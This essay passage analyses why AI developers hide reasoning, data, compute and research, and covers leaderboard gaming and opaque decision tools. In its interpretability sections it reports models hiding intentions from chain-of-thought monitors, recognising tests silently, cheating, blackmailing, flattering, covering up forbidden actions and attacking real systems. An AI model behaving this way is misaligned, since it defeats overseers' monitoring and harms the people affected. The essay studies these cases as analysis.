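OpenAI had two main reasons for hiding its models' raw reasoning from customers. First, it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was planning something harmful. If customers could read the reasoning, OpenAI would have to train the model to keep it presentable, and the model might learn to stop writing down bad intentions while still acting on them. Second, OpenAI wanted to protect its lead. A competitor can collect a strong model's reasoning and train a cheaper model to imitate it, a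 technique called distillation. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of distilling OpenAI's models.

The argument about monitoring is a good reason to withhold the text from the public, but not from researchers who agree to keep it confidential, since they wouldn't pressure OpenAI to tidy it up. The concern about rivals is harder to address, because each additional reader could leak the text.

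A customer who pays for reasoning she cannot see does not know whether it was necessary, much like a car owner paying for a repair. She can compare her total bill with what another developer would charge, which limits how much anyone could overcharge her.

In early 2025 DeepSeek let users read all the reasoning of its R1 model. Asimov Addendum reports that this was hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers to follow, and that Anthropic, which had relatively more business customers than OpenAI, then showed Claude's reasoning in full. But in May 2025 Anthropic began summarising the longer passages of reasoning with its Claude 4 models, and Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries. By mid-2025 the three leading American developers all withheld at least some reasoning that DeepSeek would have shown. They gave up a feature that customers liked, which suggests that they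 valued the protection more, although concern about monitoring may also have played a part.

### Training data and lawsuits

Secrecy about training data protects developers from the people who own the data as well as from rivals. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, to settle a class action by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. The court had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not that it could build a permanent library from pirated copies. The case therefore depended on where the files had come from. The authors' lawyers learned the extent of the downloading from evidence that Anthropic had to hand over in the lawsuit, and they could not have learned it from a summary that mentioned only "publicly available data".

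Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows how much exposure can cost, but secrecy is worth less than that. Anthropic owed the money because of what it had downloaded, and secrecy could only have reduced the chance of having to pay. If withholding a list of sources lowers the chance of such a loss by ten percentage points, secrecy is worth $150 million, and openness would have to bring in at least that much business to make up for it.

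A developer that bought or licensed all its training data could advertise the fact, as IBM does, and so put pressure on rivals to disclose their sources or look as if they have something to hide. Such pressure has not led to much disclosure of training data. Judges still disagree about when training on copyrighted work is lawful, so even a developer that paid for every book may worry that publishing a list of them would help authors sue it.

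Developers seldom say they are secretive because they fear lawsuits, and it would be unwise to say so in court. In its challenge to California's training-data law, for example, xAI describes the danger of disclosure as coming from competitors. A developer that only wants to keep its sources from rivals can let authors check for their own books under a confidentiality agreement, so one that refuses to do this is probably worried about legal claims.

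Another finding in the Index hints that liability matters. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published tests of the risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that good results attract customers, while an account of the risks could help people who have been harmed to sue.

### How outsiders misjudged Claude

Because developers keep the numbers secret, researchers have for years used clues such as chip purchases and performance to estimate how much computing power went into leading models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that estimates for Claude had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

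That number matters because California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold in their laws on frontier models. Some proposals for international agreements also depend on monitoring the largest groups of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such agreements would miss dangerous work if developers can build leading models with less computing power than anyone assumed. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may still have exceeded the threshold.

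An overestimate of a model's training compute could help its developer. Competitors might spend money on chips instead of looking for better methods, and lawmakers might set a compute threshold too high to cover the models they meant to regulate. There is no sign that Anthropic planned this, and the secrecy could also have hurt the company, for instance by making its models seem less energy-efficient than they were.

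Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its pretraining loss, which is evidence against the view that such numbers are always worth hiding. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a chart of his company's pretraining loss a month earlier. He proposed that companies use the measure to agree on limits, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. When two rivals disclose the same thing, neither loses ground to the other, although the disclosures help companies that are behind both.

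Anthropic earned none of the nine points for computing power in the 2025 Index, one of which was for explaining how it divided that power among its teams. To give the public better information about the pace of development, it has since published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how it allocates computing power, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee that work. Once a company has a reason to publish information it called proprietary a year earlier, it may find that it can do so without much harm to itself.

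### Avoiding blame

Opacity can also protect whoever uses a system to make decisions about people. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that uses a questionnaire and a criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the program's weighting of the answers as a trade secret.

In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required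 future reports to carry a warning to judges about the program's limits, including that the company kept its weightings secret.

Everyone involved could therefore place the responsibility elsewhere. The judge could describe the score as one factor among several, and the company could say that judges, not its software, passed sentence. Nobody had to defend the weightings, which may not have been worth much. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. In line with the experiment with secret numbers, silence benefits weak products most, and a court that knew about the formula's accuracy might have hesitated to buy the program.

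The second case comes from health insurance. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a tool that the American insurer UnitedHealth used through a subsidiary to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a "care-support tool". The news outlet STAT found that managers had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusals of such care had more than doubled after the tool came into use.

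According to a lawsuit by patients' families, about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. At those rates, if the company refused care to 100,000 people, fewer than 200 would appeal and at most about 180 would win. Nearly everyone else would go without the care or pay for it themselves. The true share of wrong decisions was probably below nine in ten, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But even a much lower share would mean the company kept a great deal of money it owed.

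UnitedHealth resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to hand over policies, training materials, staff performance records and documents from its internal AI review board. It is unclear how much the company earned from the secrecy, because frail patients rarely appeal whatever they know, and the figures don't show how many more would have appealed if they had seen the reversal rate. The secrecy did delay questions about the pattern, which was simple enough to see without understanding the model.

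### Good reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy is justified. A company has less reason to spend years finding a better way to train models if it must immediately hand the result to competitors. Some details could also help an attacker. Google told the Index's researchers that describing its data sources could make it easier to poison them by planting material that would corrupt a future model. But companies can use the same concern to justify too much secrecy. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed in general terms how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think this reduced their security little or not at all. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

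People may also exploit a rule once they know it. If an email provider published the words its spam filter looks for, spammers would avoid them. Cofone argues that this danger, known as gaming, arises only when three conditions are met: people can change what the system measures, the change is easy, and it doesn't make them more deserving of the result. Spammers meet all three. A borrower who pays her bills on time for five years because she knows the lender will look at her payment history meets only the first, because the change takes years of effort and makes her a better borrower.

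Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, note that gaming an algorithm wastes people's effort and leads to worse decisions when undeserving applicants succeed. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that openness can make an algorithm's predictions more accurate even if some people game it.

### Telling good reasons from excuses

A company with something to hide can give the same reasons for secrecy as one with a legitimate interest to protect. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ. In their view, public bodies and some private companies act as the public's agents when making important decisions about people. The agent knows why it wants secrecy but the public doesn't, so a court or regulator should not simply accept the agent's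 explanation.

Cofone and Strandburg propose looking first at the system's mistakes. Suppose an insurer's tool decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. If it wrongly refuses 50 people and wrongly pays 50, the insurer gains little from the errors. If it wrongly refuses 95 and wrongly pays five, the errors save the insurer money, so it has little reason to fix them. Cofone and Strandburg would presume that a company should disclose more when its system's errors are strongly lopsided or differ greatly between social groups, unless the company has a good explanation. A company can publish error rates without revealing code or giving applicants anything to exploit, even when the model is too complicated for its makers to explain.

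An uneven pattern of errors isn't necessarily a sign of wrongdoing. A cancer test, for example, should produce more false alarms than missed tumours, because a missed tumour is worse. Differences between groups are hard to interpret, as COMPAS shows. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the program's errors using public records from a Florida county. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for either group. Both statements can be true, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that means the same for both will generally produce different error rates. The error rates could not prove that Northpointe had acted badly, but publishing them raised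 a question that the company had been able to avoid by keeping its weightings secret.

Errors are also hard to count when nobody learns the right answer. If a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Patients who did not appeal refusals based on nH Predict left no record of whether those refusals were wrong. A general-purpose chatbot has no single pattern of errors, because its tasks are as different as drafting poems and judging job applications. The method therefore suits a company that uses a model for one kind of decision better than the developer that supplies the model for many uses.

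Cofone and Strandburg also argue that a company can disclose information to some people without disclosing it to everyone. They distinguish three audiences, which are the people whom a system judges, the wider public, and competitors. Each wants different information, though competitors can read anything that the public can. Cofone suggests showing the public how many people a system accepts and refuses, and how often it is wrong. Regulators would receive the company's detailed studies testing the system, and independent auditors could read the code under a confidentiality agreement. The Minnesota court did something similar when it ordered UnitedHealth to give particular documents to particular people without publishing any code.

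Such an arrangement would leave developers most of their protection from rivals but remove much of their protection from claimants and blame. Its weakness is that the public has to trust whoever sees the evidence. For its report on Anthropic, METR saw material that no competitor could, and it had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something important to METR's conclusions, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing. But METR warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers could not judge whether METR had chosen the right one.

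## Whether developers gain by understanding their own models

A court or an evaluator can ask a developer for existing evidence, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's report, but not for an explanation that nobody has worked out. Researchers cannot yet explain most of what happens inside a language model. Interpretability research could supply more of these explanations, but a developer might prefer not to have them, much as Dye's sellers gained when buyers doubted whether the sellers had anything to disclose.

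### Reasons not to look

Understanding a large model is slow and expensive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the April 2025 essay that Salvaggio quotes, Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that matches a concept people can recognise, such as hesitation. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's. Researchers and chips used to find the rest can't be used to build the next model, and a developer that waited until the search was finished would release late.

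Anthropic appears to think that falling behind would be very damaging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. He also thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety, which it may do because companies write these documents to satisfy investors and regulators. But a developer that fears losing a race has little reason to pause for research that doesn't make its models more capable.

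A developer can't keep all the benefits of research into its own models. If it publishes a way to find a certain kind of fault, its rivals can use the method without paying for the research.

A developer that studies its own model may find a fault it would rather not know about. It must then fix the fault, report it, or release the model anyway and perhaps explain that choice to a judge. UnitedHealth had to hand over documents from its AI review board, and a memo describing a known fault would be especially useful to a claimant's lawyer in such a case. A developer that never looked has no such memo to hand over, but this protection is incomplete because a court may ask what a careful company would have discovered.

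Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, give an example of an unwelcome discovery. They examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer that had relied on a method like this would have to start again. Anthropic published the result on its own website, but the models tested were publicly available ones, not Claude.

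### A model simple enough to copy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that opacity also persists because companies can own opaque models and charge for them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she compares COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis, with a model that fits in one sentence. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, and courts pay for a licence. The two were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

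Nobody can make much money from a model that consists of three rules, because a court that has read the rules never needs to buy them again. Rudin expects that companies that charge per prediction would lose their profits if customers switched to models this simple.

The company that sells COMPAS also loses nothing when people make mistakes in its survey. It chose to ask for 130 entries, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the surveys will contain an error. A prisoner may serve a longer sentence because of such an error.

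Rudin's main example, COMPAS, is about secrecy rather than inscrutability. As she points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and anyone who had the formula could probably follow it. Northpointe profited by withholding a model that it understood. Rudin also accepts that ownership pays for new products. BreezoMeter's model rated the air as good during the 2018 California wildfires, when other models rated it dangerous, but she suggests that the company might not have developed its technology if it had been required to make its models transparent. Her alternative is to pay the creator of a readable model a lump sum and release the model to the public.

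The argument depends on a simple model doing as well as a complicated one. In Scallan's (2026) interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin blames "some kind of mystique around black boxes" for the belief that black boxes must be more accurate. Records of loans or crimes contain so much randomness that a complicated model can't find much that a simple one misses. Rudin and her collaborators have proved versions of this mathematically.

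That reasoning does not apply to most uses of language models. No short list of rules can write a working program or translate a contract, so OpenAI and Anthropic have no equally capable readable model to offer instead. An explanation of a language model also wouldn't let a rival copy it. Anthropic has traced how Claude answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas: a pattern for Dallas sets off one for Texas, which helps set off one for Austin. A competitor that reads this learns something about language models in general, but it still needs the weights, or the data and computing power to train its own model.

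Rudin's argument applies better when a customer uses a language model for one narrow decision. Suppose a bank pays a developer for each loan application the model processes, and a study shows that four facts about the applicant determine nearly all of the model's answers. The bank could replace the model with a spreadsheet that uses those four facts and stop paying the developer, so the developer would have no reason to help the bank find this out.

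### What understanding could earn

Rudin came to prefer readable models because they worked better. As she told Scallan, she was helping the electricity company Con Edison decide which parts of New York's power grid to repair, using messy records that went back to the 1880s. Her first, opaque model gave nonsensical suggestions. When she switched to simple models, the company's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above what the opaque methods had achieved. Rudin adds that on a fixed set of data the methods differed by 1% at most, so the gain came from what the engineers noticed and corrected.

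Amodei makes a similar case for language models. In one exercise, an Anthropic team gave a model a hidden fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that would detect a wide range of faults before release. He set a goal of reliably detecting most of them by 2027.

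Amodei also expects explanations to have commercial value. Some businesses avoid AI in finance and safety-critical work because they can't put limits on its mistakes. He notes that the law requires mortgage lenders to be able to explain their decisions, so they can't use a model that nobody can explain, however accurate it is. Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in such industries, and Amodei told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in interpretability themselves.

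This plan is in some tension with Amodei's wish for the whole field to share the work, since the advantage would not be unique if every developer had it. Anthropic would still have a head start, experienced staff and a good reputation. Amodei also had a stake in the argument, because his company was investing in interpretability start-ups when he wrote the essay.

Amodei identifies a problem that limits the commercial return on interpretability. If a developer trains its model to make a warning sign disappear, the model may learn to suppress the sign and keep the fault. He therefore recommends great caution about training on the results of interpretability tools, and treating the tools more like a hidden exam. A company in a hurry would be tempted to train on those results anyway, which would make the tools unreliable as a test.

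At least one regulated customer wants to look inside models. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings. Banks have stronger reasons to ask for this than the doctors whose views did not depend on how much they learned about an AI tool. But Barclays' interest doesn't show that it would pay a developer more. Such methods need access to a model's internal numbers, which a customer can get from a downloadable model but usually not from a closed one. The developer of a closed model might have to supply explanations just to avoid losing the bank to an open competitor.

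### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a piece of interpretability research costs a developer 10. It is worth 8 to the developer, because it helps fix faults, and 6 to everyone else. It also has an expected liability cost of 1, because it may uncover something that ends up in court.

Society as a whole gains 8 + 6 − 10 = 4. The liability doesn't reduce this figure if it only moves money from the developer to the people it harmed. But the developer loses 3 (8 − 10 − 1 = −3), so it declines.

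Now suppose a buyer will pay 4 more for a system that comes with explanations. The developer's result becomes −3 + 4 = 1, and it does the research. Society still gains 4, since the buyer's payment only transfers part of the benefit to the developer. In general the developer goes ahead if

value to the developer + extra payment from buyers > cost of research + expected liability.

The result depends on the liability term, which could be positive instead of negative. If finding the fault early saved the developer 3 in later damages instead of costing it 1, the net gain would be 8 − 10 + 3 = 1, and the research would pay for itself without any help from buyers. But if rivals used the published findings to win customers from the developer, the research would be worth less than 8 to it.

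### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Developers have acted as if understanding their own models has some value. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 on talks between OpenAI and Goodfire, an interpretability company that Anthropic backs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times that summer, while their staff struggled to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

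A company that considers spending $5 billion on a business expects to benefit from it. But talks may not lead to a purchase, and a start-up's price reflects its people and prospects as well as its usefulness to one buyer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. OpenAI was also looking for explanations after its models had done damage, when not understanding them had become expensive. This fits the version of the illustration in which a known fault costs less than an unknown one.

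Developers also give some of their research away. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into English. One language model writes a description of the numbers, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to contain information about the numbers, but training doesn't directly reward it for being true or readable. Anthropic released the code and trained versions for popular open models. Rivals can therefore use the method on their own systems, though the released versions don't let outsiders examine Claude's activations.

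In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 232 posts across seven teams, of which 35, or about 15%, were on interpretability. That share doesn't directly measure effort, because a post can represent a week's work or a year's, and the count excludes any work Anthropic chose not to publish.

Anthropic used the English descriptions in its checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse with customers, so the finding made Anthropic's own safety tests look less reliable. A company determined to avoid such knowledge would be unlikely to look for these cases or publish them. Anthropic still released the model, so in this case interpretability informed the assessment but did not prevent a sale.

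Companies now want different things from interpretability research. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from its ambition to reverse-engineer models and towards problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar move at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully, but was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

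Private returns could explain the change. A developer keeps most of the benefit of finding out why its own model misbehaved, while a general theory of how neural networks work would help everyone, including its competitors. The older aim may also have been too hard. Amodei admitted in September 2026 how little researchers understood, which makes his 2027 goal look distant. Recent incidents have also made some questions more urgent than they were in 2025, regardless of who benefits from the answers.

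Understanding a model may also be getting cheaper. Shone and Dunlap studied individual neurons, the small units inside a model, which earlier researchers had mostly dismissed as too muddled to interpret. They found that neurons, without extra training, generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. In the illustration, the developer would do the research without payment from buyers if its cost fell from 10 to below 7.

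Outsiders are starting to do some of this work too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Goodfire as one of four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire would be assessing OpenAI after taking money from OpenAI's main rival and discussing a sale to OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, and both appear necessary in Goodfire's case.

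### Research as advertisement

Developers may benefit from interpretability research partly because it makes them look knowledgeable. Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, notes that a "Try Claude" button sits at the top of Anthropic's post about emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. She objects that the companies with the best access to a model also have the strongest reason to show that people can understand and control it, and that through their research they tell the public whom to trust as well as how the model works. She doesn't accuse the researchers of faking anything.

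The button is weak evidence. The same words appear at the top of Anthropic's general research page, so they are probably part of the website's standard menu. The research is a better test of the charge.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, chose 171 words for emotions and had Claude write 1,200 short stories about each. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions to isolate a pattern for each one. They then strengthened some of these patterns while the model chose between activities. Adding the "blissful" pattern to an activity raised its preference score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the scores follow the Elo scale used in chess, a 212-point rise means that the model would pick an activity about 77%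 of the time instead of half the time.

The paper uses the term "functional emotions" for emotional-seeming behaviour that these internal patterns help to produce, and states that such behaviour doesn't imply that the model feels anything. It also reports that the patterns influence how often Claude resorts to blackmail, cheats on tasks or flatters the user, which would not obviously help to sell the model. Anthropic's post for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), opens more invitingly, with models that say they are happy to help and sometimes seem frustrated or anxious. It suggests that the findings "could have profound implications". A reader who stopped there might form a warmer impression of Claude than the paper supports.

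Moller is more persuasive about Anthropic's research as a series. The company first showed that a model can conceal bad behaviour that survives ordinary safety training, then published tools for detecting such behaviour from the inside. Each result may be correct, and this is how a research programme normally develops. But a danger that is visible only from the inside makes the people with inside access indispensable. Outsiders can't repeat the emotion experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its weights, so they must take part of the account on trust. (Moller has an interest of her own, since the essay introduces her new publication about who gets to explain AI.)

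A developer can profit from combining interpretability research with secrecy. If anyone could examine Claude, Anthropic's explanations of it would earn the company less prestige. This need not be bad for the public, because the prospect of prestige may persuade a developer to do research it would otherwise skip. It may also lead developers to favour striking discoveries over dull checks for ordinary faults.

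### Why newer models may be harder to read

In September 2026, Mills reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading new model, was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

OpenAI told Axios that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones, and that the company did not intend this. It disputes an earlier report in The Information that a new technique for improving performance might be responsible. Lindsey says Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Two rivals are unlikely to have separately chosen such changes to seem mysterious.

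Ordinary competition could explain why models' written reasoning becomes less readable. Customers want correct answers quickly and cheaply, and every word of reasoning takes time and computing power. A developer that rewards its models for better or faster answers may end up with reasoning that is harder to read, even if nobody there wants that. Customers would hardly notice, because the leading American developers already hid much of the reasoning from them. The change would hurt the people who read the reasoning to check for misconduct, including the developer's own safety staff.

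The decline in readable reasoning gives developers a stronger reason to pay for interpretability. Lindsey cites it as one reason his team changed priorities, since researchers who can no longer rely on what a model writes have to examine its internal activity instead.

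## Whether it pays to report capabilities honestly

A developer that has tested its model must decide how much of the results to disclose, and to whom. Suppose the tests show that a new model can do most of a junior accountant's work. Investors and businesses that employ junior accountants would like to hear this. A politician worried about unemployment would ask awkward questions, and a competitor would want to know how the developer did it. The developer therefore has reason to exaggerate the result to customers and investors, play it down to regulators and critics, and tell rivals nothing.

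A public statement reaches all of these people, so a company can't easily tell each of them something different. But it can choose which scores to publish, which research to hold back and which uses of a model to leave out.

### The best of many tests

In early 2025, the most influential scores for language models came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors typed a question, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The site turned the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Because the votes were only a sample of people's preferences, each score depended partly on chance.

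Because test scores vary by chance, a developer can raise a model's published score without improving the model by testing it privately several times and publishing only the best result. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, but each test comes out 10 points too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. One test gives 1200 on average. A developer that tests twice and keeps the higher score gets 1210 unless both tests come out low, which happens one time in four, so its average is 1205. With five tests, the average is over 1209.

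Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena had allowed some developers to do this. Their data covered about two million comparisons and 243 models. For January to March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method themselves, submitting two identical copies of a small model without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising, but a developer free to choose would publish the higher score. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. They then submitted two different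 versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good enough to release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Some of that second gap may be real, and a company ought to release its better version. The published score misleads because readers don't know how many versions the company tried, so they compare the best of 27 with a rival's only attempt. Testing the chosen version again with fresh votes would remove the luck from its score. How much selection distorted the actual rankings is harder to determine. The paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

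Private tests also gave developers more of the Arena's questions to learn from. When Singh and colleagues trained a model mostly on Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons with a fixed opponent on Arena-style questions, up from 23.5% for a model trained without such data. Its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so a customer who chose it for its Arena ranking would not have been paying for better general knowledge.

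A developer may earn a high score with a different version of a model from the one it releases. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on the Arena leaderboard. When the Arena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which, as they acknowledge, competes with the companies they criticise. The Arena's organisers replied that they invited every developer to submit more models, and that the process was not unfair to one company because another chose to run more tests. But not every developer knew about the option. Singh and colleagues say they learned of it only after asking the organisers why the Arena was showing their own model to so few visitors.

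In the theory of unravelling, buyers lower their offers when a seller stays silent. They can't do so here because the company has published a score, and nobody outside it knows that 26 others exist.

### False claims about AI

Making false claims is riskier for a company than reporting only selected scores, which are still true. US authorities have pursued several companies for exaggerating what their AI could do. The main agencies are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

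| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities said was true | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty (SEC, 2024) |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty (SEC, 2024) |
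| DoNotPay, a legal service | Its "robot lawyer" could stand in for a human one | It had never tested whether the output matched a lawyer's | $193,000 payment (FTC, 2025) |
| Workado, a software company | It could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Accuracy on general text was 53% | No fine; an order to stop unsupported claims (FTC, 2025) |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant supplier | Its drive-through system removed the need for human order-takers | People had to help with the vast majority of orders | No fine; an order to stop breaking the law (SEC, 2025) |
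| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed purchases automatically | Contractors, many in the Philippines, completed them by hand | Fraud charges against the founder (federal prosecutors, 2025) |

The first five companies settled. Nate's founder had raised over $40 million from investors, and each of the two charges against him carries up to 20 years in prison.

These sums are small for a company, if not for its founder. If a false claim brings in $1 million of business and the worst outcome is a $200,000 penalty, the claim pays even if the authorities are certain to catch it, unless customers leave when they find out. The threat of prison changes the calculation, but prosecutors have to show that somebody intended to deceive.

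None of the six had trained a frontier model. The authorities could usually tell whether a claim was false by checking a simple fact, such as whether a person was taking the orders. It is much harder to prove that a developer lied when it called its model the best in the world, because which model is best depends on the test. The law therefore gives leading developers a reason to make claims that are true but selective.

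Reporting capabilities selectively has legal risks too, because US securities law covers statements that mislead investors by leaving out something important. The risk grows when a developer sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has filed to do, since shareholders who lose money can look back through everything the company told them.

### Research that companies hold back

Downplaying a result is harder to detect than exaggerating one, because outsiders cannot check a paper that was never published. Most evidence of downplaying comes from staff.

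In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, some papers had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals to publish. Three former DeepMind scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look weaker than rivals. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing this against its strategic and competitive interests.

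A company that mainly wanted to keep ideas from rivals would choose the six-month wait, since six months is a long time in AI and the researchers still eventually get to publish. But rivals could learn little they could use from a bad result about Gemini, and customers would most want to know about it.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to former staff, DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to win customers would have published that research. DeepMind may have expected OpenAI to respond by publishing weaknesses in DeepMind's models. If companies avoid publishing each other's faults for that reason, the public can't rely on competition to reveal them.

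OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its research on jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company in September 2025. In a farewell message quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on WIRED's reporting, he said the team felt a tension between rigorous research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources said the company had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred positive findings. One such finding was that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

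Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But OpenAI was also "an actor in the world", he wrote, so people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. A spokesman denied that the company had suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Chatterji reported to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who became known for managing political scandals. A research team can do honest work under such a manager, but the arrangement gives the person responsible for the company's public image authority over the team's findings.

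Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until October 2024, had made a similar complaint when he left. He wrote that outsiders reviewed the company's output from so many angles that it had become hard for him to publish on everything he cared about. This suggests a less sinister mechanism than censorship. If critics will quote any unwelcome sentence, cautious managers will remove such sentences, and the company will publish less the more closely people watch it.

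These accounts are one-sided, since people who resign over a dispute are rarely neutral about it. Not every developer plays down the effect on jobs, either. Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large part of white-collar work. Whether a company gains from publishing bad news seems to depend partly on the reputation it has chosen to build.

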